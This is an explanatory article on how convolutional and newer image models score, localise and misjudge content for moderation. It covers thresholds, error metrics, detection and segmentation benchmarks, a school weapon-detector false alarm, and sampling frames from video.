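# What convolutional image classifiers can and cannot do in content moderation: context, object localisation and altered images

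## How a convolutional classifier reaches a moderation decision

Content moderation means deciding which posts a website or app keeps up, hides or deletes. Software does much of this work for pictures. Social networks, dating apps and image hosts run image-recognition models on uploads to find nudity, violence, weapons and hate symbols. For years the standard model was a convolutional neural network (CNN), which slides small learned filters over a picture and combines their responses, layer by layer, into a prediction. The simplest kind of CNN is a classifier, which gives a whole image one or more labels, each with a score.

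Earlier filters used the share of skin-coloured pixels in a picture to measure how explicit it was. Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024) report in *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* that this method was sensitive to lighting and skin colour, and that it flagged people in bikinis. CNNs replaced this method. At the end of September 2016 Yahoo released a CNN named Open NSFW ("not safe for work"), and its engineers told The Register (2016) that they knew of no earlier open-source model for the job. Open NSFW is old, and Yahoo has stopped developing it, but enough of its workings are public for outsiders to follow a picture all the way through, which they cannot do with the models inside Facebook or TikTok.

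### Known pictures and new ones

A platform can check an uploaded image by matching or by prediction. In matching, software reduces the file to a short fingerprint, called a hash, and looks for it in a database of fingerprints from pictures that people have already judged. *Do You See What I See?* (Shenkman, Thakur and Llansó, 2021), a guide from the Center for Democracy & Technology, distinguishes cryptographic hashes, which change completely if a single pixel changes shade, from perceptual hashes, which stay similar when the picture changes only slightly. The operator chooses how similar two perceptual hashes must be to count as a match. Microsoft's PhotoDNA, the most widespread tool against known child sexual abuse images, uses perceptual hashes, as does Facebook's PDQ. Matching can keep false alarms low, and its decisions are fairly easy to explain, but it cannot identify a picture that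 nobody has fingerprinted, such as a photograph taken this morning. For new images, platforms need prediction, in which a model estimates what an image contains from its resemblance to images in the model's training data.

### From pixels to a score

Open NSFW accepts only images of 224 by 224 pixels. *Open-NSFW 2*, a later re-implementation of the model, describes how each upload is prepared. The software resizes the image to 256 by 256 pixels, saves it as a JPEG, reloads it and crops it to the central 224 by 224. It then puts the colour channels in the order blue, green, red and subtracts from each channel its average over the training images (104, 117 and 123). The developer calls the JPEG step "mysterious" but keeps it because it makes a real difference to the result. A photograph of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels is therefore squeezed into a square and reaches the network as 50,176 pixels, less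 than half of one per cent of the original number. A badge 100 pixels wide in the original is reduced to a width of about six pixels.

What remains is a grid of numbers, three per pixel. A convolutional layer lays a small block of weights, the filter or kernel, over one corner of the grid, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and adds up the products. Then it moves the filter along and repeats the sum. Here is a patch of four by four pixels in a single channel, with a bright bar that stops short of the bottom edge, and a filter that responds to a change from dark on the left to bright on the right:

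```
   patch             filter          response       after ReLU

 2  8  8  2        -1   0   1        18  -18          18   0
 2  8  8  2        -1   0   1        12  -12          12   0
 2  8  8  2        -1   0   1
 2  2  2  2
```

The filter first covers the top three rows and the left three columns. Its left column contributes −(2 + 2 + 2) = −6, its middle column contributes nothing and its right column contributes 8 + 8 + 8 = 24, for a total of 18. One step to the right, the filter covers the bar's other edge, where bright turns to dark, and the total is −24 + 6 = −18. The lower positions include the row below the bar, so their responses are weaker, at 12 and −12. The resulting grid, called a feature map, records where this one pattern occurs and how strongly.

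The width of the map is the number of positions the filter can take across the input. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) gives this width as (*i* − *k*) + 1 for an input of width *i* and a filter of width *k*, which here is 4 − 3 + 1 = 2. If the designer pads each side with *p* zeros and moves the filter *s* pixels at a time, the width becomes (*i* + 2*p* − *k*)/*s*, rounded down, plus 1. For example, a 3-by-3 filter that moves two pixels at a time over a 224-pixel-wide picture, with one pixel of padding on each side, gives a map 112 wide.

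Linking each of the 16 pixels in the patch to each of the four outputs separately would take 64 weights, but the filter needs only nine. Because it applies the same nine weights everywhere, it responds to the same edge in any part of the picture. For a colour image, the filter has a separate set of nine weights for each of the three colour channels, and the layer adds the three results. A layer has many filters, each of which produces its own map.

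The network next applies a non-linearity, commonly the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces every negative number with zero. Without a non-linearity, extra layers would be pointless, since any stack of purely linear layers is equivalent to a single linear layer. Pooling then shrinks each map by sliding a window over it and keeping only the largest or average value in the window. Max pooling reduces the small map above to the single number 18. A two-by-two window with a step of two reduces a map to 25% of its original size, according to *An Introduction to Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015). Pooling makes the network tolerant of small shifts, because the maximum often stays the same when a feature moves by a pixel. It also discards detail about position. A whole-image classifier can flag a picture as probably containing nudity, but other models are needed to mark where it is with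 a box or outline.

Later layers apply their filters to the maps that earlier layers produced, so the patterns they detect grow more complex with depth. In an example from Shenkman and colleagues, early layers pick out edges and blobs, and later ones combine these into the outline of a petal or a leaf. Open NSFW uses a version of ResNet-50, a well-known fifty-layer CNN, with half the usual number of filters in each layer. Wolfram's *Yahoo Open NSFW Model V1* lists 5,944,514 adjustable values, and the model fits in 24 megabytes.

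The network combines its last feature maps into two totals, one for "safe" and one for "not safe". The softmax function turns these into two positive numbers that add up to 1 by raising *e* to the power of each total and dividing each result by the sum of both results. If a photograph has totals of 1.0 for "safe" and 2.2 for "not safe", its "not safe" score is *e*^2.2 / (*e*^1.0 + *e*^2.2), or 0.77.

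### From a score to an action

A score of 0.77 removes nothing. Somebody has to decide what happens at 0.77, and the usual device is a threshold, the score above which a platform acts on a model's prediction. The documentation of Yahoo's model, *open nsfw*, treats scores below 0.2 as probably safe and scores above 0.8 as very probably pornographic, and it recommends human moderators for the edge cases. A platform could turn that advice into a rule:

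| Score | Action |
|---|---|
| below 0.2 | allow |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | send to a person |
| above 0.8 | remove |

The photograph goes to a human reviewer. If its "not safe" total had been 2.5 instead of 2.2, the photograph would have scored 0.82 and been removed. The sample image in Yahoo's documentation scores 0.14 and would stay up.

Whoever deploys the network sets these cut-offs, so the same model can be stricter on one site than on another. Yahoo's engineers tell developers to build a test set that reflects their own definition of acceptable content and to choose thresholds from the results. Large platforms also separate prediction from decision in their software. According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works*, one model predicts whether a post is, say, graphic violence, and a separate system determines whether to delete it, show it to fewer people or send it to reviewers. Customers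 of Amazon's moderation service, Rekognition, set the confidence levels at which an image goes to human review, as AWS's *Reviewing inappropriate content with Amazon Augmented AI* explains.

### What the labels teach

Training set the edge filter in the example and all the filters in Open NSFW; no engineer wrote them. Developers run a labelled picture through the network and measure how far the output is from the label, a quantity called the loss. The fine-tuning code in *Open-NSFW 2* uses a common measure, cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the correct label. If the correct label for the photograph is "not safe", a score of 0.77 gives a loss of 0.26, and a score of 0.14 would have given a loss of 1.97. The software calculates which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, shifts all the weights slightly and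 goes on to the next batch of pictures.

Yahoo's team trained its network in two stages. The network first learned to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 everyday categories, which gave it useful filters for edges, textures and shapes. The team then trained it further on pictures that people had labelled suitable or unsuitable for work, which the team never released.

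The finished model splits each upload's score between two outputs. According to Yahoo's documentation, it covers only pornographic images, not sketches, cartoons, text or graphic violence. A photograph of a mutilated body still receives a score, but that score relates only to pornography, so a low one is no evidence that the picture is fit to publish. Extending the model to violence requires violent pictures, labels for them and another round of training.

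Labels also reflect the judgement of the people who made them, and people often disagree about which images are unsafe. For *UnsafeBench*, a benchmark of image safety classifiers, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) had three members of their team label 12,932 images as safe, unsafe or unusable. Two labelled every image and the third broke ties. Although they were researchers working from written definitions, their agreement was 0.47 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is unanimity. A model trained on such labels learns the majority's view of the disputed images as well as the clear cases.

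Some training sets are labelled by software instead of people. NudeNet, a widely used open nudity filter, learned from roughly 160,000 such images, so it also learned any consistent mistakes the labelling software made. Other training sets are very small. MultiHeaded, one classifier in the benchmark, learned five categories, including sexual and political content, from 800 AI-generated images.

### Counting the errors

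Two measures describe how well a classifier and its threshold do together. Precision is the share of flagged items that are truly violating. Recall is the share of violating items that are flagged. Take 1,000 uploads of which 100 break the rules, with invented figures for three possible thresholds:

| Threshold | Violating, flagged | Harmless, flagged | Violating, missed | Harmless, left alone | Precision | Recall | F1 |
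|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 60 | 10 | 40 | 890 | 86% | 60% | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 40 | 20 | 860 | 67% | 80% | 0.73 |
| 0.2 | 95 | 150 | 5 | 750 | 39% | 95% | 0.55 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.2, without changing the model, catches 35 more violating pictures but also flags 140 more harmless ones. AWS warns customers that raising the minimum confidence has the opposite effect, making flagged content more likely to be inappropriate but leaving some content untagged.

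The three-way rule above makes the choice easier but does not remove it. On these figures, the platform deletes 70 pictures automatically, ten of them wrongly, and lets 755 through, five of them violating. The other 175 go to reviewers, who will find four harmless pictures for every violating one. How wide to make that middle band depends largely on how many reviewers the platform will pay for.

The last column holds the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is twice their product divided by their sum. It is low whenever either is low, so it is useful for ranking models, and Qu and colleagues use it for that reason. But F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, and a platform may have good reason not to. In the table, F1 is highest at a threshold of 0.5, where a third of all flags are wrong. That may be tolerable if flagged images get a second look, but much less so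 if they are deleted. Plain accuracy is an even worse guide, since the classifier in the top row is 95% accurate but misses 40 of the 100 violations, and accuracy becomes more misleading as violations become rarer.

Riccio and colleagues measured something close to this trade-off. They ran three open nudity classifiers, all CNNs, on 143 contemporary artworks that social media platforms had censored and on 3,043 pornographic pictures from Reddit. They counted every flagged artwork as a mistake, which assumes that platforms should allow all of these artworks.

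| Classifier | Censored artworks flagged | Pornography flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo's model (OpenNSFW2) | 47.9% | 94.7% |
| NudeNet | 34.7% | 95.8% |
| Private Detector, from the dating app Bumble | 21.5% | 72.2% |

Bumble's model flagged the fewest artworks of the three, but it also flagged less pornography, much as a model with a raised threshold would. Riccio and colleagues conclude that it is more permissive towards nudity in general and no better at telling art from pornography. NudeNet flagged fewer artworks than Yahoo's model and slightly more pornography, and changing a single threshold cannot improve both figures at once. Since the models have similar designs, the researchers look to the training data and how it was labelled for an explanation. All three models gave the same verdict on only 60 of the 143 artworks.

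### Which models do the work now

Many current moderation models are no longer convolutional, and their names may not show it. One name can also cover very different models, as NudeNet does. The version that Qu and colleagues benchmarked is a whole-image classifier built on Xception, a CNN. Riccio and colleagues describe theirs as a ResNet-50, also a CNN. The current package, *NudeNet* 3.4.2, from July 2024, is an object detector trained from the YOLOv8 model family. It is still convolutional, but it draws boxes and assigns each box one of 18 labels, including exposed feet, armpits and bellies. An error rate measured on the old classifier is weak evidence of how the new detector performs.

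Users of the detector also have more to decide. *SHIFT* (2026), a paper on steering image generators, uses it at a threshold of 0.6 and counts a picture as inappropriate if any of the detector's nine "exposed" labels appears, so a bare foot is enough.

A second family starts from CLIP, a general-purpose model trained on images paired with text. CLIP converts an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that is close to the embedding of a text describing the image. CLIP does most of the visual processing, so the moderation classifier can be very small. NVIDIA documents one such classifier, modelled on a detector from LAION, an organisation that publishes large image datasets. It takes 768 numbers from CLIP, passes them through layers of 64, 512 and 256 units, and returns one score. The safety filter in the image generator Stable Diffusion instead measures how close an image's embedding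 is to those of 20 sensitive concepts, such as "nude", and blocks the image if it is too close to any of them. Q16, another common filter, compares the embedding with two learned prompts, one for morally positive images and one for morally negative ones.

*SHIFT* uses a vision transformer version of CLIP for Q16. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and relates every patch to every other, whereas a CNN slides filters over neighbouring pixels. Falconsai's *nsfw_image_detection*, an openly available classifier, is also a vision transformer. These models still score images for categories that people chose in advance, and people still set the threshold.

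Of the five conventional classifiers in Qu and colleagues' benchmark, four use CLIP and only NudeNet is a CNN trained from scratch. On sexual images, NudeNet had an F1 score of 0.62, against 0.74 to 0.79 for the three CLIP-based models with a comparable overall result. About half of the test images were AI-generated, which put NudeNet at a disadvantage because it was trained on real-world images. On the real-world images alone, it still had the lowest score, at 0.65. This suggests that CLIP's features help, but the models' training data also differ, so the gap cannot be attributed to design alone.

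Amazon and Google sell comparable commercial services, but neither company discloses the full design of its model. Amazon's Rekognition returns a hierarchy of labels, each with a confidence between 0 and 100, according to AWS. Platforms disclose even less about their in-house systems. Researchers therefore use open models as stand-ins, which Riccio and colleagues defend because the underlying technology is believed to be similar. That belief is becoming outdated as platforms adopt newer systems. Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation* quotes a January 2025 statement in which Meta said it had begun to use large language models for a second opinion before some enforcement actions. PYMNTS's *Meta Phases Out Human Moderators as AI Detection Outpaces Teams* reported that in March 2026 the company announced that new AI systems would take over enforcement work from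 its outside contractors over the next few years.

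## Finding where objects are: detection and segmentation

Object detectors and segmentation models both show where things are in a picture. A detector draws a labelled box around each object it finds, while a segmentation model labels each pixel. Shenkman and colleagues compare these outputs with a classifier's, using the example of a protester holding a sign with a hate symbol on it.

| Model | What it reports | Moderation question it can answer |
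|---|---|---|
| Classifier | "Person", "sign" and "hate symbol", each with a score | Does this upload need a closer look? |
| Object detector | Four labelled boxes: two people, a sign, a symbol | Where is the symbol, and how many are there? |
| Semantic segmentation | A category for every pixel | How much of the picture does the symbol fill, and which pixels would a blur have to cover? |
| Instance segmentation | A separate outline for each person, the sign and the symbol | Whose outline touches the sign? |

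Semantic segmentation labels pixels only by category, so two people standing shoulder to shoulder merge into a single region, while instance segmentation labels each person separately. All four outputs would be much the same if the words on the sign condemned the symbol.

Training a model to give finer outputs takes more labour. For a classifier, people only label each training picture. For a detector, they draw a box around every object, and for segmentation they trace each object's edge.

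### Scoring a box

A box is four numbers, such as the x and y coordinates of its top left corner, its width and its height. A detector's box almost never exactly matches the one a person drew, so researchers need a rule for what is close enough. They usually measure the match with intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

Say a person has marked the hate symbol with a box of 100 by 100 pixels, and the detector's box is the same size but sits 50 pixels too far to the right:

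```
shared area      50 × 100                    =  5,000
total area       10,000 + 10,000 − 5,000     = 15,000
IoU              5,000 / 15,000              =  0.33
```

Many benchmarks count a detection as correct only if its IoU is at least 0.5. By that rule the detector has made two errors, a false alarm and a missed symbol, although its box covers half of the symbol. The box's position makes no difference if the platform deletes the whole upload, but if the platform blurs only the area inside the box, half the symbol stays visible.

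If the pass mark is an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.5, a predicted box 100 pixels wide can be up to 33 pixels off sideways and still pass. The rule is stricter for small objects. A sideways error of four pixels leaves a 100-pixel box with an IoU of 0.92 but lowers a 12-pixel box's to 0.5. For segmentation, researchers calculate the same ratio by counting the pixels inside the two outlines.

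### How a detector finds its boxes

The older detectors work in two stages. R-CNN, the first of the family, uses selective search to group neighbouring pixels of similar colour and texture into about 2,000 candidate regions. It then runs a CNN separately on each region to classify it, which is very slow. Fast R-CNN runs the network once over the whole picture and takes each region's features from the resulting feature map. Faster R-CNN also replaces selective search with a small network that proposes regions from the same map. Mask R-CNN adds a step that outlines the object inside each box, which makes it an instance segmentation model.

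One-stage detectors, such as YOLO ("You Only Look Once") and SSD ("Single Shot Detector"), skip the proposals. They lay a grid over the picture, and for each cell the convolutional layers predict in one pass whether an object is there, what it is and where its box should go. The current version of NudeNet is a one-stage detector. Shenkman and colleagues wrote in 2021 that one-stage detectors were considerably faster than two-stage ones but tended to make more mistakes.

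Speed matters when a platform has to check large numbers of pictures. The strongest detector tested in *The Elephant in the Room* (Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos, 2018), a version of Faster R-CNN, took 1.83 seconds per picture on a high-end graphics card of the time. At that rate, one card would have needed about three weeks to process a million pictures.

Detectors of both designs tend to put several overlapping boxes on one object, and a step called non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates. The software keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box of the same class that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the best remaining box. Suppose a detector returns three "hate symbol" boxes with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and the overlap limit is an IoU of 0.5. If the 0.8 box has an IoU of 0.7 with the 0.9 box, the software deletes it. The 0.6 box lies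 elsewhere in the picture, so the software keeps it as a second symbol. The step can also delete a correct box, for example when one person stands largely in front of another.

### Average precision

Precision and recall depend on the threshold, so a comparison of two detectors at one threshold can mislead. Average precision (AP) covers all thresholds at once. Suppose that a test set contains four hate symbols and a detector returns five boxes, which the researchers rank by score:

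| Score | IoU of at least 0.5? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 100% | 25% |
| 0.90 | yes | 100% | 50% |
| 0.70 | no | 67% | 50% |
| 0.60 | yes | 75% | 75% |
| 0.40 | no | 60% | 75% |

Each correct box raises recall by 0.25, and AP multiplies each increase by the precision at that point: 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.69. The fourth symbol adds nothing because the detector never found it. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of the APs for all classes, so it can be high even when the detector does badly on one class. COCO, a Microsoft benchmark of everyday photographs with 80 object categories, also averages over IoU requirements from 0.5 to 0.95, which gives lower figures than a requirement of 0.5 alone.

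AP depends on the order of the scores and not on their size, which is a defect for anyone who has to set a threshold. If every score in the table were halved, AP would stay at 0.69, but a platform that acts only on scores above 0.5 would find nothing. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) make this objection in *SAM 3* and count only predictions that score above 0.5.

### Where the evidence for a label lies

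A whole-image label may not come from the object it names. In a ResNet, the design behind Yahoo's nudity classifier, the last feature maps of a 224-pixel picture measure seven by seven cells, and the network averages each map before it computes a score for each label. A map with a response of 49 in one cell and zero in the other 48 has the same average as a map with a response of 1 in every cell, so a strong cue in one corner gives the same score as a weak cue spread across the background. Training doesn't require the cue to be the right object either. If most of the training pictures of a symbol show it at rallies, a crowd alone may raise the symbol's score.

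Heat maps recover part of the lost position. Grad-CAM, a widely used method, starts from one label and calculates how much the label's total would rise if the values in each feature map rose slightly. That gives each map a weight. In every cell, Grad-CAM multiplies each map's response by the map's weight, adds up the products and sets negative sums to zero:

heat in a cell = max(0, sum over all maps of weight × response)

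If a map for crossed lines has a weight of 0.4 and a response of 5 in one cell, and a map for crowds has a weight of −0.2 and a response of 3 in the same cell, the heat there is 2.0 − 0.6 = 1.4. The software then stretches the seven-by-seven grid over the photograph and colours it according to the heat.

A warm patch on the protester's sign is evidence that responses in that area raised the "hate symbol" score. If the warm patch is on the crowd instead, the developers have good reason to check their training pictures. But the map is coarse. Each cell stands for a square of 32 by 32 pixels and draws on a much wider area. The map does not separate the effect of the symbol's shape from that of its colour, and it does not show the regions that counted against the label, because negative sums are set to zero. It also does not show that the label is correct, or that the label would change if the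 part of the picture under the warm patch were removed.

Answering that last question requires changing part of the picture and running the model again. Rosenfeld and colleagues did this with a photograph of a half-hidden cat that the YOLOv3 detector had labelled a zebra. Blanking everything outside the box did not change the label. When they also blanked the pixels inside the box that did not belong to the cat, the label changed to "cat". When they then filled the area outside the box with random noise, it changed to "dog". Although this is only one picture, it shows that a detector's label can depend on pixels outside its own box.

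### Small, hidden and oddly placed objects

Small objects are the first to become hard to make out when software shrinks a picture. *Falcon Perception* (2026), from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, describes a segmentation model that takes text prompts and reports its results at several resolutions. On very crowded scenes, the model's F1 score rose from 3.9% at 448 by 448 pixels to 61.0% at 1,024 by 1,024. Resolution mattered less for deciding whether an object was present, so a low-resolution model may correctly report a knife but be unable to locate it. The remedy is to give the model more pixels, either by running it on a larger image or by examining the picture region by region, as some systems do to find hidden nudity. Both take more computing time per upload.

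To test how detectors cope when one object gets in the way of others, Rosenfeld and colleagues cut an object out of one COCO photograph, pasted it into another and moved it across the picture in small steps. In their main example, they moved an elephant through a living room. The detector missed the elephant in many positions and labelled it a chair in one. It also stopped detecting a cup and a book elsewhere in the room.

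They then measured the effect on 29 pictures. A position counted as disturbed if the average IoU between the original objects' boxes before and after was below 0.5.

| Positions counted | Share disturbed |
|---|---|
| All | 20.6% |
| Pasted object covers at most a fifth of any original object | 6.7% |
| Pasted object covers no original object | 4.5% |

Most of the errors therefore came from objects being partly hidden, but some affected things the new object did not cover. Non-maximum suppression can cause such errors. If the elephant hides part of a chair and the chair loses its box, a weaker box that the chair's box had suppressed may reappear. Each cell of a feature map also draws on a wide area of the image, so a new object can alter the features of things it does not touch. In a small side experiment, Google's text-reading service read the same sign as "dog bi" or "La Cop" depending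 on where the researchers had put a keyboard in the picture, although the keyboard was far from the sign.

The detectors in this test date from 2018, and pasted objects have unnaturally sharp edges and appear next to things they are rarely seen with. Rates for ordinary photographs are probably lower. But memes and collages have the same properties as the test images, and social networks receive many of them.

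Classifiers can also fail when an object appears in an unusual pose. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered 3D models of 30 vehicles and street objects against a plain background. Inception-v3, a CNN classifier from Google, labelled 83% of the pictures correctly when the objects appeared from common viewpoints. With random positions and rotations, it labelled the median object correctly only 3.09% of the time. Of the poses that misled Inception-v3, 99.4% also misled a ResNet-50 and 75.5% misled the YOLOv3 detector.

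The 3.09% figure understates how well the network would do on ordinary uploads, because the random positions include many in which the object is far away and tiny, and others that people rarely photograph, such as an upside-down school bus. But tilting an object by about eight degrees from a pose that the network had labelled correctly was sometimes enough to change the label. Extra training on awkward poses of the 30 objects did little to improve the labelling of other objects in the same classes. Alcorn and colleagues tested no weapons, but a pistol pointing straight at the camera also shows little of its usual outline.

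### A bag of crisps in Baltimore County

Shenkman and colleagues illustrate look-alikes with pictures of chihuahuas and blueberry muffins. A more serious case came from a school security system that relies on the same kind of model, though not for content moderation. On 20 October 2025 (Baltimore County Public Schools, 2025), Omnilert, an AI weapon detector connected to the cameras at Kenwood High School in Maryland, flagged a student, Taki Allen, as possibly carrying a gun. Police officers pointed their guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. Allen told The Banner, a Maryland news outlet, that they found only a Doritos bag.

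The human check on the alert partly worked. School safety officials quickly determined that there was no weapon, according to Tsui and Sottile in *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*. *Doritos Mistaken for Gun by Baltimore, Maryland High School*, from Security Sales & Integration, reports that the district's security department cancelled the alert, but the principal did not know this and the police became involved.

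It is less clear what the detector responded to. The company blamed the lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way Allen held it. The Banner reported that the state's Office of the Inspector General for Education concluded that the perceived threat was the movement of his hand, not the bag. The inspector general found no bias and called for more training with the technology. A box around the hand and the bag would not settle the disagreement, because it marks a location without identifying the feature that raised the score.

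The case does not give an error rate either. The system analyses footage from more than 7,000 cameras, and calculating its precision would require a count of its other alerts, both correct and incorrect.

### What has changed since 2021

In 2021 Shenkman and colleagues ranked the tasks of automated content analysis by difficulty. Without the entries on speech, their ranking looked like this:

| Simpler | More difficult | Very difficult |
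|---|---|---|
| Objects, such as contraband or symbols | Telling very similar objects apart | Complex actions |
| Objective qualities, such as blood or clear nudity | Overcoming attempts to avoid detection | Live video |
| | What is happening in a scene | Subjective context |

Objects were easy to find only if they were on the model's label list. A detector trained on COCO's 80 categories has no label for a hate symbol, so it draws no box or assigns a wrong label. Detecting each new extremist emblem therefore required labelling more images and retraining the model.

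Open-vocabulary detectors remove much of that work, because the model searches for whatever object the user names in text. *Promptable Concept Segmentation from Above* (2026) traces their rapid development from Grounding DINO and OWLv2 in 2023 to YOLO-World in 2024, which gave up some accuracy to run in real time. Meta released the best-known current model, SAM 3, in November 2025. It takes a short noun phrase, or an example marked with a box, and returns an outline for every matching object. It is built on transformers, not a CNN, and its developers trained it on 4 million different phrases and 52 million outlines, plus a larger synthetic set.

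SAM 3 predicts whether the named object is in the picture separately from where it is. It calculates one presence score for the whole image, multiplies each candidate object's score by it, and reports the candidates that end up above 0.5. A candidate with a score of 0.95 is reported if the presence score is 0.9, because the result is 0.86, but not if the presence score is 0.3, because the result is 0.29.

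SAM 3 reached a box AP of 56.4 on COCO without training on that benchmark, while Rosenfeld's strongest detector, which had trained on it, reached 43. Carion and colleagues built a harder test, SA-Co/Gold. Its score multiplies the quality of the outlines when the object is present by a measure of how accurately the model detects whether the object is there, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. SAM 3 scored 54.1, compared with 24.6 for the best earlier model and 72.8 for people. The test covers everyday subjects such as food and sports equipment and does not single out weapons or extremist emblems, so these figures are not an estimate of performance in moderation.

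Models have also become better at telling look-alikes apart. SAM 3's developers trained it with "hard negatives", phrases for things that the model is prone to detect in a picture although they are absent. In a shorter training run, using 30 such phrases per image raised the presence measure from 0.44 to 0.68. A platform could do the same with phones, toys and tools that resemble guns, if it collects the examples.

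The model processes a picture in 30 milliseconds on a current data-centre chip. But each phrase is a separate query (*Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation*, 2026), so the computation grows with the length of a platform's list of banned objects.

The wording of the phrase also matters a great deal. Wu, Liu and Zhen (2026), in *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects*, ran the model on photographs of glass. It found something in 93% of them with the prompt "glass" but in only 1% with "see-through object". The model computes an internal map before it applies the presence score, and this map outlined the glass almost equally well for both prompts, with IoUs of 0.88 and 0.84. The model had therefore located the glass when prompted with "see-through object", but a low presence score usually blocked the result. On pictures of camouflaged animals, the animal's name produced a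 detection 67% of the time and "camouflaged animal" 6%. The March 2026 update, SAM 3.1, has nearly the same detection rates. A moderator who types "concealed weapon" may well get no result for a picture in which "knife" would have found the weapon.

Newer models have overtaken SAM 3 in some respects. The Falcon team's benchmark sorts prompts by what the model needs in order to pick out the right object, and includes a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-30B. The figures are F1 scores:

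| What the prompt requires | SAM 3 | Falcon Perception | Qwen3-VL-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising a simple object | 64.3 | 65.1 | 69.2 |
| Reading text in the picture | 24.6 | 38.0 | 61.2 |
| Understanding position | 31.6 | 53.5 | 52.9 |
| Understanding relations between objects | 33.3 | 49.1 | 55.2 |
| Finding every object in a crowded scene | 58.4 | 72.6 | 8.9 |

A platform would do better with the vision-language model for picking out one protester's sign by its slogan, but far worse for outlining every sign in a packed square. Falcon Perception is weaker than SAM 3 at recognising that an object is absent, with a presence measure of 0.64 against 0.82 on Meta's test. That is a serious drawback for moderation, where nearly every upload lacks the banned object.

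Image generators can now segment images too. In *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026) tuned Google's Nano Banana Pro to give its answers as images. When instructed to mark a skateboard in pure yellow, it produces an image whose yellow pixels give the skateboard's outline. The tuned model beat SAM 3 on street scenes, with a mean IoU of 69.9 against 65.2. With help from a small language model, it scored 47.5 on SA-Co/Gold, behind SAM 3's 54.1, though SAM 3 had been trained on data of that kind. Results vary widely without special tuning. *Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?* (2026) found that the Nano Banana models were consistently strong, while Seedream-4.5 produced no usable outlines.

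The middle column of the 2021 ranking has changed most where developers combine models. Carion and colleagues use a large multimodal model to break a complicated request into noun phrases, send them to SAM 3 and check the outlines it returns. Meta's *SAM 3.1* (2026) gives the example of a request for the object that controls and guides a horse. On a test of such indirect descriptions, the best combination scored 77.0, against 65.0 for the best earlier system. The handling of subjective context has changed much less. SAM 3's task covers only things a person could point to in the picture, and its annotators could reject phrases that did not meet this condition.

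## Following objects and actions through video

A video is a series of still pictures, or frames, usually 24 to 60 per second. A platform can run a classifier or detector on each frame separately, which is enough to find a hate symbol or a naked body, but not when the rule concerns what somebody does. Shenkman and colleagues give the example of a person on a ladder, who may seem to climb down instead of up if software gets the frames in the wrong order. A single frame of one person gripping another's arm could come from a rescue or an assault.

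*The "something something" video database for learning and evaluating visual common sense* (2017) describes a training set with separate labels for moving an object from left to right, moving it from right to left, and only pretending to pick it up.

Many newer models, however, make little use of frame order. *What Happens When* (2025) reports that two sizes of LLaVA-OneVision, a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, both kept more than 82% of their original accuracy on nine benchmarks when the frames were shuffled. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) reports that another such model, Qwen3-VL, scored 0.551 on clips of facial expressions with the frames in order and 0.554 with them shuffled, while vision-only video models did far worse after shuffling. A model can often guess the event from the people, objects and setting,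 which may be enough to tell whether a video contains a fight, but not who struck first.

People cannot always tell whether a clip is playing forwards or backwards either. In an experiment described in *Which Way Does Time Flow?* (2025), ten people watched 360 three-second clips forwards and backwards. They misjudged 39% of the reversed clips and 9% of the forward ones.

### Choosing which frames to check

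Checking every frame takes a lot of computing power. *Attacking Automatic Video Analysis Algorithms* (Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues, 2017) cites a 2015 YouTube report that users uploaded over 400 hours of video every minute. At 30 frames per second, that is 720,000 new frames each second. SAM 3 takes 30 milliseconds per picture on a data-centre chip, so YouTube would have needed about 21,600 chips to look for a single banned object in every frame. Checking one frame per second of video would have taken 720 chips.

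The saving comes at the price of missed events. Suppose a system checks one frame per second of a 30-frame-per-second video, and a weapon is visible for ten frames. The weapon may appear at any point between two checks, so the chance that a checked frame shows it is:

10 / 30 = 0.33, or about one in three

If a weapon is visible for a third of a second and the system checks one frame per second, there is about a 33% chance that a checked frame shows the weapon. If the classifier recognises the weapon in 80% of the frames that show it, the chance of catching it falls to 27%. Checking three evenly spaced frames per second guarantees that one of them shows the weapon, but takes three times as much computation.

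Software can also choose frames by their content. According to Shenkman and colleagues, Microsoft's Azure moderation service divides a video into shots and runs an image model on key frames from them. A program can find the cuts between shots by counting the pixels of each brightness in every frame and looking for a sudden change in the counts. This works well for edited clips, but footage from a head-mounted camera may contain no cuts, even when a lot happens in it.

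The system must then combine the scores of the frames it has checked, and averaging them can hide a short event. If it checks 60 frames of a one-minute video, and one scores 0.95 while the rest score 0.05, the average is 0.065. Using the highest score instead preserves the event, but a single false alarm can then flag the whole video. A model that wrongly flags 1% of harmless frames would flag 45% of harmless one-minute videos if its errors were independent. The real figure would be lower because neighbouring frames look alike, so errors tend to cluster.

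Choosing frames predictably creates another weakness. In March 2017, Hosseini, Xiao and Poovendran tested a new Google service that labelled the contents of videos (*Deceiving Google's Cloud Video Intelligence API Built for Summarizing Videos*, 2017). They inserted a picture of a car, a building, a plate of food or a laptop into three of Google's sample videos, so rarely that viewers would hardly notice. In all 12 combinations, the service's top label described the inserted picture. For example, it labelled a video of animals "Audi" with 98% confidence.

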